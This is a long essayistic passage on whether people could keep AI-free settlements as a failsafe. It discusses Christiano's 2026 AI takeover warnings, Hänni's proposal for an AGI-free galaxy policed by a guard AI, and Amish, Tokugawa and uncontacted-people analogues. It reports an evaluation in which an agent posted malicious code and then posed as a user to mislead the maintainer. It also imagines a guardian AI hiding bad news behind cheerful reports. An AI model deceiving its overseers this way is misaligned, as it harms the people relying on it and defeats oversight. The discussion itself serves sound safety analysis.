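Dai thinks the problem extends beyond a few foolish groups, and that perhaps hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competition. In his account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other people, or because other people adopted those standards to avoid conquest or to keep up. Without competitive pressure, standards could drift as fashions in clothing do, since people hold beliefs partly to show which group they belong to. He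 adds that new technology, such as cable news and social media, can unintentionally disrupt good habits. He guesses that bad deliberation, including people asking their AIs to lock in mistaken values, could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

Christiano replies that he sees little evidence of societies getting permanently stuck in this way. Where societies have gone badly backwards, he says, threats of violence and insecure property often played an essential part, and his plan would remove both. His own guess is a loss of about 20%. Half comes from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and competition might prevent about half of those. The other half comes from harder mistakes, most of which competition wouldn't fix. He worries most about people locking in a bad view before they can reconsider it, so he favours restricting some kinds of binding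 commitment.

Dai answers with examples of recent decline. He says that people in local policy debates now judge an argument by the speaker's race and sex, and that several people close to him were certain that the 2020 US election had been stolen. He also asks why Christiano expects nearly everyone to abandon bad ideas eventually, and how that would happen.

Dai's examples are weak evidence for his theory, because the people in them lived in a highly competitive society and competition didn't correct them. Christiano's evidence is also weak, since no society has ever been as rich and safe as the ones he proposes. But Dai is right to ask for a mechanism. Suppose that in each generation, a community with sound habits of thought has a 10% chance of losing them, and a community without them has a 5% chance of regaining them. In the long run, two-thirds of communities will lack sound habits at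 any time. If competition raises the chance of recovery to 40%, that share falls to a fifth. So a settlement's founders need to plan for recovery as well as try to prevent decline.

### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a related plan, the long reflection. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* quotes Ord's description of a time when humanity has secured its long-term future and can decide without hurry which future it wants. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a research agenda that gives spreading to the stars as an example of an irreversible decision that might have to wait. Ord wants humanity to reach safety before it reflects, while in Christiano's plan the competition can continue during the reflection.

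The proposed lengths of the deliberation vary enormously. *Long reflection*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, thousands or millions of years from Dai, and perhaps a million years from MacAskill. Christiano had in mind ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, and wasn't sure that even this was realistic.

Christiano estimates that each year's delay in settling space loses only about a billionth of the future's value, so a million years would lose about 0.1%. But longer reflection also allows more drift. With the illustrative rates above and no competition, a community that starts with sound habits has a 10% chance of being in the bad state after one generation, and about a 67% chance after many.

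### Christiano's 2026 warning

Christiano's plan depends on AIs that people can trust, and he now doubts that people will have them in time. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee oversees the AI company OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years.

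Two months later he was more worried. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AIs pursuing their own goals would control Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance is "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as they can.

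In an interview published a few days later, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1% and gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a figure of maybe 20% for the same period, but this also covers people caught up in collateral damage. In September Christiano had cautioned that his numbers express personal beliefs and don't come from a precise model, so the rise since then reflects his growing worry rather than a measured increase in risk.

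Part of his concern is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts an example he used in Toronto. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project. When the project's human maintainer got in the way, the agent posed as a user of the product to argue that the code was reasonable.

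If developers trained Alice's guardian to earn high ratings from her, it might protect her well, or it might send her cheerful reports and block any news that contradicted them. She would probably rate it the same either way, because her isolation would stop her from finding out which it was doing.

According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several together might do better. If three approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. But if all three relied on people to judge an AI's answers, an AI that could fool those people might defeat all three approaches, which would be another common-cause failure.

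Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano's picture is close to what he might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. The timing matters a great deal to Christiano's plan because Alice needs a trustworthy AI before the competition becomes too fast for her. If superintelligence arrives within a year or two, she may have to accept whichever AI is available.

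Christiano now wants AI companies to pause their research on better algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now". He wants the pause to last at least until the companies can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because slowing down would achieve much less if a rival could steal the work and continue it. This pause is far narrower than the one he thought Alice and Bob would struggle to agree on, since it would not restrict factories, elections or most other competition.

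A settlement that does without AI needs no trustworthy guardian, which may count in its favour given his warning. But he also fears that many people would die after a takeover if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable, and a farming valley shares that environment. Three years is also very little time to found a town, since the first children born there would still be toddlers and all the adults would have grown up somewhere else.

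## A galaxy without AGI: Kaarel Hänni's proposal

In Christiano's plan, Alice depends on a guardian AI for her food and her news. Kaarel Hänni, another AI safety researcher, wants people to be able to choose a life with almost no AI in it. His forum note *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* asks anyone who lets an AI improve itself to make sure every living person can move to a galaxy with a permanent ban on AGI.

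Hänni thinks nobody should let an AI "foom", or rapidly improve itself until it is far more capable than people. He addresses his request to developers who do so anyway, and it also covers slower routes to that level of capability, such as AIs building their own successors.

The note dates from 2025 or early 2026 and appeared on LessWrong under the username kh. The same person posts as Kaarel on a mirror of the site and thanks Jake Mendel and Dmitry Vaintrob for working on ideas with him. ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers, lists both as co-authors of Kaarel Hänni, so kh is probably Hänni.

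### The offer

People who chose to move would wake up on a planet as similar as possible to Earth before AGI, with institutions close to today's. Nothing outside their galaxy could affect it, and they probably couldn't see out of it.

The institutions would be hard to keep going if few people went. If one person in a thousand went, the planet would have about eight million inhabitants, and perhaps nobody who could run a chip factory. Hänni asks for a setup that would work despite the missing people but doesn't describe one. An AI would probably have to design it, so the settlers would start with an AI's idea of how a small parliament or hospital should work.

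Hänni wants AGI to have as little influence as possible on people's thinking before they decide. If an AI has already manipulated them, it should reverse the effects as far as it can. Ideally, each person's pre-AGI self would make the decision, but an AI that reconstructed those selves could easily make them a little more inclined to stay. It would be simpler to ask people now and keep their answers on paper, although someone who wants to leave at thirty may feel differently at seventy, when AI could cure her cancer.

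Hänni suggests several variations. The ban could last 100 or 1,000 years, so that people could let AI in after much more thought. Each person could become two copies, one of whom moves while the other stays. There could be many AI-free galaxies with different rules, and each person could design the starting state of one and invite friends to send copies.

AIs could also provide limited services, such as preventing unwanted deaths, protecting a democratic system or supplying textbooks. Hänni finds this scary because each service would greatly change human life, and he wants people to think carefully before accepting any. A physics textbook written by an AI might save the settlers two hundred years of research, but it would also influence which questions they thought worth asking.

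### Separation by cosmic expansion

An AI's signals could reach a settlement on Mars within minutes, but they might never reach one in a distant enough galaxy, because the space between galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Hänni suggests a galaxy so far from all other intelligent activity that no trace of that activity would ever reach it.

In the far future, the distance between two galaxies that gravity doesn't hold together will double about every 12 billion years. Once they are more than about 17 billion light years apart, a signal sent from one will never reach the other, because the gap will grow faster than light can cross it. Two galaxies that are 100 million light years apart today will reach that limit after between seven and eight doublings, or roughly 90 billion years.

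Hänni accepts that the travellers might have to spend a very long time in cryosleep. A star like the Sun lasts only about ten billion years, so a galaxy of such stars would burn out while they slept. He therefore suggests starting the galaxy's formation at a suitable time in the future.

Throughout that time, an AI would look after the frozen travellers. It could alter their memories or never wake them, and nobody would find out. Cosmic expansion would protect them from AIs elsewhere only after they had depended completely on this one for several times the present age of the universe.

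The settlers would also need an isolated galaxy or an entire cluster. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post about humanity's prospects under AI rule, points out that gravity holds clusters of galaxies together, so the galaxies in a cluster can still communicate after trillions of years.

A settlement this completely separated couldn't serve most of the purposes of a failsafe. The settlers could survive, but they couldn't send out doctors or warn anyone about a mistake, and nobody elsewhere could observe them for comparison. Their galaxy would preserve a mostly AI-free line of development for its own inhabitants but wouldn't help people elsewhere.

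### How much is a galaxy?

Hänni estimates that there are around ten reachable galaxies for each living person, so one galaxy shared by everyone who leaves would be a modest request. His estimate looks too high. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, citing a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. With about 8.2 billion people alive in 2025, that is roughly half a galaxy each.

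The main proposal survives this correction easily. One galaxy in 4 billion is the same proportion as $50 out of a $200 billion fortune.

The correction matters more for another of Hänni's claims, that an AI's self-improvement will have failed massively unless each living person gets at least 1/(1,000 × the 2025 world population) of all accessible resources, which is a thousandth of an equal share. If there were ten galaxies per person, that minimum would be a hundredth of a galaxy, and 100 people could pool their shares to live in a galaxy of their own, as he proposes. With half a galaxy per person, about 2,000 people would have to pool their shares to get a whole galaxy. A group of 100 would still have billions of stars, but cosmic expansion wouldn't separate them from whoever owned the rest of the galaxy.

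His threshold is also very low. If everyone received exactly this much, humanity would control 0.1% of the accessible universe, and AIs could have the rest.

Even so, an AI might not give people anything. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to a billionaire. For the AI, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would be like giving away a couple of dollars, but billionaires don't give you a couple of dollars just because they can afford to. The post's author replies that billionaires can't afford to solve every problem of that size, whereas there is only one humanity to save. The author acknowledges that this reply assumes the AI cares about people at least slightly.

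Whether one galaxy is enough for a good future depends on how much value extra resources add. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, and each galaxy has 100 billion stars, one galaxy would be worth about 53% as much as all 4 billion galaxies together. If value is proportional to the number of stars, it would be worth one four-billionth as much. Hänni thinks the outcome could be "really quite good" if value grows much more slowly than resources, many different paths of human development are acceptable, and people without AI avoid destroying themselves for a long time.

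### A ban that needs an AI

The settlers or their descendants could invent AGI again. To prevent this, Hänni would station an AI in the galaxy that is supposed to enforce the ban on AGI and otherwise stay out of human life. He says this AI would plausibly have to stay more capable than the inhabitants forever. His "AGI-free" galaxy would therefore contain an extremely capable AGI.

Enforcement alone would affect people's lives a great deal. If the guard destroyed every computer above a certain power, weather forecasters and drug designers would have to use weaker machines, and ambitious students might avoid computing. After two centuries, the galaxy's science would have adapted to the guard's limit, and a different limit would have produced a different society. The galaxy also would not show how people develop when left to themselves, since people left to themselves might well build AGI.

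The guard would also have to decide what counts as AGI. Hänni asks whether people could gradually add artificial components to their brains that eventually did most of their thinking, and whether they could upload their minds to computers. If each generation replaced 5% of the remaining biological thinking, slightly more than half of all thinking would be artificial after fourteen generations, though no single generation would have made a dramatic change.

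Hänni would prefer to let people become vastly more intelligent if they did it slowly and carefully, but he doubts that anyone can write a rule in advance that allows this and still bans AI. He might leave the rule vague, because the guard will have to make many subtle judgements anyway. Those judgements would give it great power over human development. Allowing memory implants but banning uploading, for example, would be one of the most important decisions in the galaxy's history. A ban of 100 or 1,000 years would reduce the problem, since its definition would only have to make sense for that long.

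Very intelligent people could be dangerous too. Hänni, writing as kh, quotes an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that enhancing human intelligence creates a deeper alignment problem than AI does, and that its only advantage is that it will happen later. Hänni disagrees, partly because he thinks improving an existing mind generally has many advantages over creating a new one. In notes he posted as Kaarel, he suggests changing small parts one at a time, with an earlier version of the mind ready to reverse any change that goes wrong. This might work for one careful person, but a whole society would also have to stop people from skipping the checks to get ahead of their rivals.

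### Could the guard last?

A permanent ban requires an enforcer whose aims never change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on the website of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Error correction can keep a digital record of the goal intact, and storing copies in many places can protect it from local accidents.

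An AI that keeps learning might still come to interpret its goal differently. The report suggests starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each difficult decision, or letting many copies with slightly different backgrounds vote. If each of eleven copies independently had a 10% chance of making a mistake, a majority would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But voting reduces only random errors. Somebody has to brief the fresh copies on inventions they have never seen, and if the briefing described an implant that finishes people's thoughts as a kind of hearing aid, all eleven copies might allow it.

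A more extreme safeguard is to prevent any reasoning that might change the AI's values, or even to halt technological and social progress so that unfamiliar cases never arise. A guard that did this to the galaxy would defeat its purpose, which is to let people develop in their own way.

Even a very reliable guard is unlikely to last forever. A guard with a one in a million chance of failing in any thousand years has only about a 0.1% chance of failing over a million years, but it is almost certain to fail over a trillion. This favours the 1,000-year ban, although the settlers' descendants would need some other protection when it ended.

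The claim in *AGI and Lock-in* also depends on developers solving alignment and on the institution having uncontested economic and military dominance, with enough surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival. In Hänni's galaxy, the guard might have to watch every laboratory. The report is mainly about whether such an institution is feasible, so it provides little evidence that anyone would build one or that it would protect the right things.

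### The pets of kind owners

People might not be free under the guard even if it lasts and never exceeds its instructions. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people who live with a superintelligence are not free, however kind it is. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to take their interests into account. On this account, an owner dominates even a dog that has the run of the house, because the owner could shut it in the kitchen at any time.

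On this account, power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest it. Citizens can demand reasons from their government and, as a last resort, overthrow it. The people in Hänni's galaxy could argue with the guard, but they couldn't overthrow it, because it would always be more capable than they were. If they could overrule the guard, they would be freer, but the ban would last only as long as they supported it.

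Sparrow also considers an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm people. He thinks people would still be unfree, because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also increase the risk that its idea of people's interests would diverge from their own.

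This standard is very demanding. It would mean that a small country next to a nuclear power is not free, yet its people have good reason to prefer their situation to occupation. Settlers might likewise accept a guard with the power to do anything, as long as it only ever confiscated computers.

Sparrow's practical point is harder to answer. People who live at the mercy of a superior try to please it, and find it harder to plan because they worry about how it will react. An engineer in the galaxy might abandon a harmless design in case the guard misunderstood it. The settlers could spare their descendants this worry by never telling them about the guard, but it would then be influencing them in secret, as Daneel does.

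### Nobody comes to help

Hänni's rule against outside interference has no exception for atrocities. Outsiders would not stop people in the galaxy from killing themselves with an engineered virus, becoming fascist, or torturing others on a vast scale. Some people already regard factory farming as torture on that scale.

The rule is this strict because an AI with permission to prevent atrocities would have to decide what counts as one, and it might end up deciding how people raise their children or treat their animals. But the guard would be present during a massacre and could probably stop it with little effort. Hänni's rule would let it confiscate the killers' most powerful computers but not their guns. Many of the victims would never have consented to this arrangement, because only the first generation chose to come.

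As one of the optional services, AIs could revive dead victims in a separate place that has no contact with the galaxy. Hänni compares this to going to heaven. If the living knew about it, they might take killing less seriously.

A commenter on Hänni's note worries about the separation itself, imagining humanity split into a million or a billion galaxies according to exactly how much AI each person wants. The commenter values the unity of humanity and would prefer a compromise in which people who don't want to deal with AI have some protection from it but still live among others.

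This objection is strongest against the version with many galaxies, but even one galaxy would divide families. If one person in a hundred chose to go and everyone decided independently, about nine in ten of those who went would leave behind all ten of their closest friends and relatives. In practice, families would discuss it, and some people would go or stay reluctantly. Copying people wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the copy who moved would still lose anyone who hadn't also sent a copy. The commenter's compromise would keep families together but expose everyone in them to some of the AI's influence.

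### Why Hänni asks anyway

Hänni thinks there is less than a 1% chance that everyone will get the share of resources he describes, because he expects AI companies to create alien minds that disempower humanity. He also agrees with critics that developers who adopted his goal would hardly improve their chances of success.

He asks mainly to make developers consider what they would be trusting an AI to do. It would have to protect much weaker beings through trillions of years of change. He calls it "grossly insufficient" for an AI to behave nicely in familiar circumstances and write nice essays about ethics.

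Hänni is addressing people who would let Anthropic's AI, Claude, improve itself and then govern forever. If they think that would go very well, they should also expect that Claude could set aside one galaxy and leave it alone. If they suspect that the AI guarding it would develop its own interests and take the galaxy's resources, they have the same reason to distrust the AI that governs everything else. This argument exposes an inconsistency in some people's optimism, but a developer could avoid the inconsistency by being confident about both the guarding and the governing.

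The request also rules out replacing existing people with happier ones. In a comment posted as Kaarel, Hänni warns that a kind AI could drift towards some form of utilitarianism, the view that the best action is the one that produces the most welfare. He thinks nearly every version would justify using the atoms in people's bodies for something else. A specific promise to the people alive now might protect them better than general kindness. He would look for minds that have kept difficult promises when they expected no reward. Developers could test AI systems for this today, provided the systems didn't realise they were being tested.

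Hänni looks to marriage for ideas about how a mind could stay committed while it changes. But spouses can grow together, whereas the AI would have to keep caring about people who could no longer follow its thinking.

He sees one open route to a good outcome. People would ban AI, strengthen the ban whenever necessary, and become more intelligent together. Those who die in the meantime would be frozen so that they could claim their share later. Writing as kh, he recommends developing human abilities instead of smarter AIs for at least the next hundred years. People would then have to enforce the ban themselves, but they could also change it.

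## The Amish, Tokugawa Japan and uncontacted peoples

The people in Hänni's galaxy would live beside a guard they could never overrule. Some real communities have lived beside societies that could overrun them and still kept out much of those societies' influence. The Amish of North America choose which technologies to adopt. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns confined Europeans to one small island. A few peoples in the Amazon and the Andaman Islands avoid outsiders altogether.

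### How an Amish church decides on a telephone

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population at 421,200 in June 2026, up 32% since 2017. Hardly any outsiders join, but families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults.

The Amish need large families, as well as children who stay Amish, to grow this fast. If couples had only two children each and 85% of those children stayed, a community would shrink by 15% every generation, and a town of 8,000 would have about 4,900 people after three.

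Each of the 3,285 church districts, usually 20 to 40 households, has its own mostly unwritten rules, called the Ordnung (German for "order"). According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, the bishop decides which issues the members vote on, although he comes under pressure to raise one if enough people want it. Leaders may allow a device for a trial period, or wait to see how it affects another district. Twice a year, two weeks before communion, the congregation reviews the whole Ordnung, and communion can't go ahead until the members agree. Anyone who keeps a forbidden device after several warnings risks excommunication and shunning, which end if the person confesses.

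The Amish mostly judge a device by what it would do to their community. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a settlement where about 100 construction crews left for work every day. The crews needed to make calls, but ministers feared that private text messages would lead to affairs and smartphones to pornography. The crews instead used a "black-box phone", a landline telephone attached to a box that connects it to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts, it is awkward to carry, and the whole crew can hear the call.

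The founders of a failsafe settlement could copy the trial periods and regular reviews, but they should expect people to break the rules. Ems often met Amish people who owned a mobile phone against their church's rule, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account.

### ChatGPT on a flip phone

Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old Amish man in Holmes County, Ohio, had to research an excavating machine for his employer. His church bans smartphones, so he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, which connects callers to an AI voice. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts this and reports local historian Marcus Yoder's estimate that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that would be fewer than 2,000 people. The estimate could miss people who reach AI by calling from an ordinary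 phone.

Most of the known Amish use of AI is for business. Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* reports that Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, says he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His cousin John likes that he can't use a chatbot in bed. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) reports that another cousin, Daniel, a minister, helped his congregation decide to ban smartphones and social media but allow flip phones and filtered internet access. Daniel also had a chatbot help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him.

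Rules about devices can miss an AI that people reach through a device they already have. Lewis's church had allowed flip phones for talking to people, and then a company offered an AI that members could call. This required no new device, so the members had nothing new to discuss. A failsafe settlement with even one telephone would need a rule about what its residents may talk to.

### What the Amish take from outside

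The Amish depend on the surrounding society for much of their safety. According to Elizabethtown College's *Government*, they refuse military service and forbid even self-defence, so soldiers and police from outside the community protect them. They pay income, property and sales taxes, and their businesses sell to outsiders.

The Amish also use ordinary hospitals. In *Sharing the Load*, Rohrer and Dundes (2016) interviewed 11 Amish adults in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, about a mutual fund that charges each adult $125 a month and pays 80% of major medical bills. The community can't train its own surgeons, because its children leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14. After a dependence failure, the Amish could teach their neighbours to farm with horses, but they couldn't provide surgery.

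American law accommodates the Amish in ways that a new settlement couldn't rely on. Since 1965, they have been able to opt out of Social Security, the state pension system, but Rohrer and Dundes note that the exemption covers only religious groups that already existed at the end of 1950. It also didn't cover Amish people who worked for Amish employers until 1988. An Amish employer had asked the U.S. Supreme Court to extend it to him and his workers, but lost in 1982.

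Toleration can also shrink. New York ended religious exemptions from school vaccination in 2019, after a measles outbreak, and fined three Amish schools $118,000 in 2022 (Curtis 2026, *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines*). A federal appeals court ruled against the Amish, reconsidered at the Supreme Court's request, and ruled against them again (Terrell 2026, *Second Circuit Upholds New York Vaccine Mandate Against the Amish*). The Amish have asked the Supreme Court to step in once more. In December 2026 the Supreme Court turned down a Maine father who wanted his son exempted from that state's vaccine rules (Totenberg and Hopz 2026, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*).

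A dispute in Minnesota may be a better guide to what a settlement would face. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Mille Lacs County replaced its paper building permits with electronic ones. Hallowell (2026), in *First Liberty*, quotes a lawyer for two Amish congregations, who says that members had no way to apply and built their homes anyway. The county later brought back a paper form for an extra $50, but one man still went to jail. This is only the lawyer's account. The switch to electronic permits probably wasn't aimed at anyone, but a town without AI could end up breaking the law in the same way if banks, courts and tax offices come to deal only with people's AI agents.

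### Japan's guarded island

The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, could keep foreigners out without anyone's permission. During the 1630s they forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries they saw as a threat. When Portuguese envoys returned in 1640 to ask to resume trade, the government executed 61 of them.

Some trade continued with China, Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north. The only Europeans allowed were the Dutch, who came to trade and did not try to spread Christianity. From 1641 they had to live on Dejima, an artificial island in Nagasaki harbour about 120 metres long, joined to the town by a single guarded bridge. Usually fewer than twenty Dutchmen lived there. Officials searched their ships, Japanese interpreters handled their conversations, and the Dutch had to supply regular reports of world news.

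More came through over time. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban on foreign books as long as they didn't promote Christianity. In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku and some colleagues took a Dutch anatomy book to the dissection of an executed criminal. They compared its pictures with the organs and found that the book was right where their own texts were wrong. Although they knew very little Dutch, they published a translation three years later. The translation helped launch "Dutch learning", which grew to include astronomy, gunnery and electricity. In 1849 a smallpox vaccine arrived through Dejima and spread across much of the country within a year.

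A failsafe settlement could adopt Sugita's method and admit only outside ideas that its people can check for themselves. It would accept a pump design, because people can test whether the pump works, but it would reject advice on raising children. Some risk would remain, because a series of reliable pumps would give people a reason to trust the same source's advice on raising children.

The shoguns also received warnings through Dejima. They learnt that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War, and in 1852 the Dutch told them that an American fleet was coming. But the government had banned large seagoing ships since the 1630s, and it had no navy that could respond. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and a letter demanding better relations. He came back with a larger fleet early the next year, and in March 1854, less than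 nine months after his first arrival, Japan signed a treaty opening two ports to American ships. This ended a policy that had lasted for more than two centuries. The shogunate fell in 1868.

### No contact in Brazil and India

For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials tried to contact isolated peoples in the Amazon, often by leaving them knives and cooking pots. Epidemics followed. The Panará accepted contact in 1973, and two years later only 79 of several hundred were alive.

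In 1987 the government's Indigenous affairs agency, Funai, stopped seeking contact. Its staff now look for abandoned camps and gardens, restrict entry to the land around them, and guard the rivers that lead into it. They make contact only if a group seeks it or is in serious danger. Funai has records of more than a hundred isolated groups, but has confirmed the existence of fewer than thirty.

The policy works badly where outsiders want what is on the land. The Javari Valley, which has more isolated groups than anywhere else, is about the size of Austria but has only a few guard posts. Gunmen killed a Funai worker near there in 2019. In 2022 illegal fishers killed Bruno Pereira, who had led Funai's work on isolated peoples, and the journalist Dom Phillips. In the state of Rondônia, protection came too late. Funai protected about 8,000 hectares of forest there for one man, the last survivor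 of a people whom ranchers had probably massacred. He lived alone there for about 26 years and died in 2022.

India's protection of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, has worked better. A 1956 regulation bars outsiders, and boats must stay at least five nautical miles away. Officials used to visit with coconuts but stopped making regular trips in the 1990s. Perhaps 50 to 200 people live there. In 2018 an American missionary, John Chau, paid fishermen to take him to the island, and the islanders killed him. Another American landed briefly in 2025 and left a can of cola, and police arrested him two days later. The patrols miss some people, but nobody has built a road or a logging camp on the island. The Jarawa, who live on nearby islands, have a main road through their reserve. They had a measles outbreak in 1999, soon after they began to mix with outsiders.

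The Sentinelese are safe mainly because of an Indian law, though they have almost certainly never heard of the law or the government that made it. Their arrows can stop a missionary but couldn't stop the Indian navy, even if the islanders may well believe that the arrows keep outsiders away. Beckstead counted isolated peoples among the refuges the world already has, but their safety partly depends on governments that might not survive the catastrophe.

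### Insulation by permission

The Amish and the Sentinelese can keep a stronger society out because that society allows it and, in the case of the Sentinelese, enforces the separation. Japan fits this pattern less well. The shoguns enforced their own isolation policy, since no European power in 1640 could have profitably invaded from the other side of the world. The policy failed once a much stronger outsider decided to end it. A settlement founded alongside today's AI systems might be in the same position as Japan in 1640, and its early success would be weak evidence that it could stay isolated after the AI improves.

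Three cases can't establish a general rule, and these are a biased sample because societies that failed to keep outsiders out are much harder to find today. Even the Amish have lasted only in some places. Rohrer and Dundes note that the last Amish church in Europe closed in 1937.

The cases suggest that outsiders more reliably tolerate a separate community when they give up little by doing so. North Sentinel has little that anyone wants, whereas the Amazon has gold and timber. The founders of a settlement might therefore do well to choose land with no minerals, no good site for a data centre, and soil no more fertile than they need to feed themselves.

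### How an AI differs from Perry

Perry could threaten only the places his ships could reach, and the Dutch on Dejima could talk to only a few people at a time. An AI can talk to many people at once by running copies of itself. Talking to each of 8,000 people in a valley for half an hour a day would take 4,000 hours daily. A human organisation would need 500 persuaders working eight-hour days to do this, while an AI would need only phone lines and computing power.

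An AI can also say something different to each person. A missionary brought much the same message to everyone, and officials at Nagasaki could search a ship for Bibles because a Bible is a fixed text. An AI could talk to a farmer about his yields and to his wife about their son's cough, so an inspector would have to listen to every conversation to know what it was telling people.

The stronger societies in these cases were also divided, which helped the weaker ones. Some of the Brazilian officials who had made contact with isolated peoples campaigned to end the practice, and outsiders who cared about religious liberty helped the Amish in court. A settlement might find no such allies among AIs if they were all copies of one system.

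In other ways an AI could be a better neighbour to isolated peoples than human outsiders are. It could watch every river in the Javari Valley at once, and nobody could shoot or bribe it. It also couldn't infect anyone with measles. The risk of disease is the best argument for leaving isolated peoples alone, and it doesn't apply to an AI, so the founders of a failsafe settlement would have to justify the settlement's isolation on other grounds.

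### The children

In 1972 the US Supreme Court considered how far parents may go in raising children apart from the modern world. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16. Three fathers, two Old Order Amish and one Conservative Amish Mennonite, were each fined $5 for taking their children out after the eighth grade. MTSU's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* explains that the court sided with the fathers six to one because high school threatened their way of life. Chief Justice Warren Burger also wrote that one or two more years of school would do little for children who were already learning to farm and keep house.

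Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. One of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she agreed with her parents, but nobody had asked the other two. Justice Potter Stewart answered that nothing suggested the children disagreed with their parents (Morgan, 1986, *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*), which is a weak answer if nobody asked them. Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, pointed out that many Amish children leave and have to make their way in the wider world.

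The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", and *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) treats Yoder as a test case for it. One reply is that every upbringing closes off some futures. A child who has always had an AI tutor may never learn to work through a hard problem alone, and will probably never run a farm with horses. But the two upbringings are not equally limiting if that child can read about Amish life and try it, while an Amish child has neither the schooling nor the money to leave.

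Rothschild (2025), in *The Right to Exit Religion*, argues that the freedom to leave was central to Yoder, although courts have mostly overlooked it. Leaving always involves some loss, so he takes the right to mean that the loss must not be so great that it keeps people from leaving. He thinks it sometimes is that great for Hasidic Jews in New York. Hasidic schools there deny many children, especially boys, a basic secular education, and state courts have given custody to Hasidic parents over former spouses who left the community.

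The founders of a failsafe settlement might not be able to rely on Yoder. Burger wrote that someone who rejected modern values for personal or philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not have the same claim as a religious community. People who join a settlement because they think AI has a 10% chance of going badly wrong have reasons much closer to Thoreau's than to those of the Amish.

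High retention doesn't prove that people freely chose to stay. At 16, Amish teenagers begin *rumspringa*, a period of a year or more when they may try cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptised. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie, 2005) asks whether this gives them a meaningful choice. They might stay because they like the life, or because they have only eight years of schooling and everyone they love is Amish. A settlement could find out more by offering every 18-year-old two years' rent and tuition in the city. If most still came home, that would be much better evidence of consent than retention alone.

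Medicine is harder, because a sick child can't wait until 18 to choose. If AI medicine saved one more child in every thousand, a town with a hundred births a year would lose about one child a decade by refusing it. India also withholds medicine from the Sentinelese, who have never had the chance to ask for it, but it can argue that visiting doctors might start an epidemic. A failsafe settlement couldn't make that argument. It could send seriously ill people to an outside hospital, as the Amish do, but this would let in some AI influence, though probably not much.

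Allowing every young person to try life outside would let in far more AI influence. If everyone in the valley spent a year in the city at 18, after forty years nearly all the adults under 58 would have lived with AI assistants and brought home what they had learnt from them. But if they never went, they would have no good way of knowing what they were giving up.

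## How far AI influence reaches people who do not use it

A young woman who comes home to an AI-free valley after a year in the city can pass on whatever she picked up from AI to neighbours who have never used it, even if she never speaks to a chatbot again. This spillover weakens a settlement's insulation. It also makes AI influence hard to measure, because the obvious method is to compare users with non-users, and the non-users may have been influenced too.

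### Why the comparison falls short

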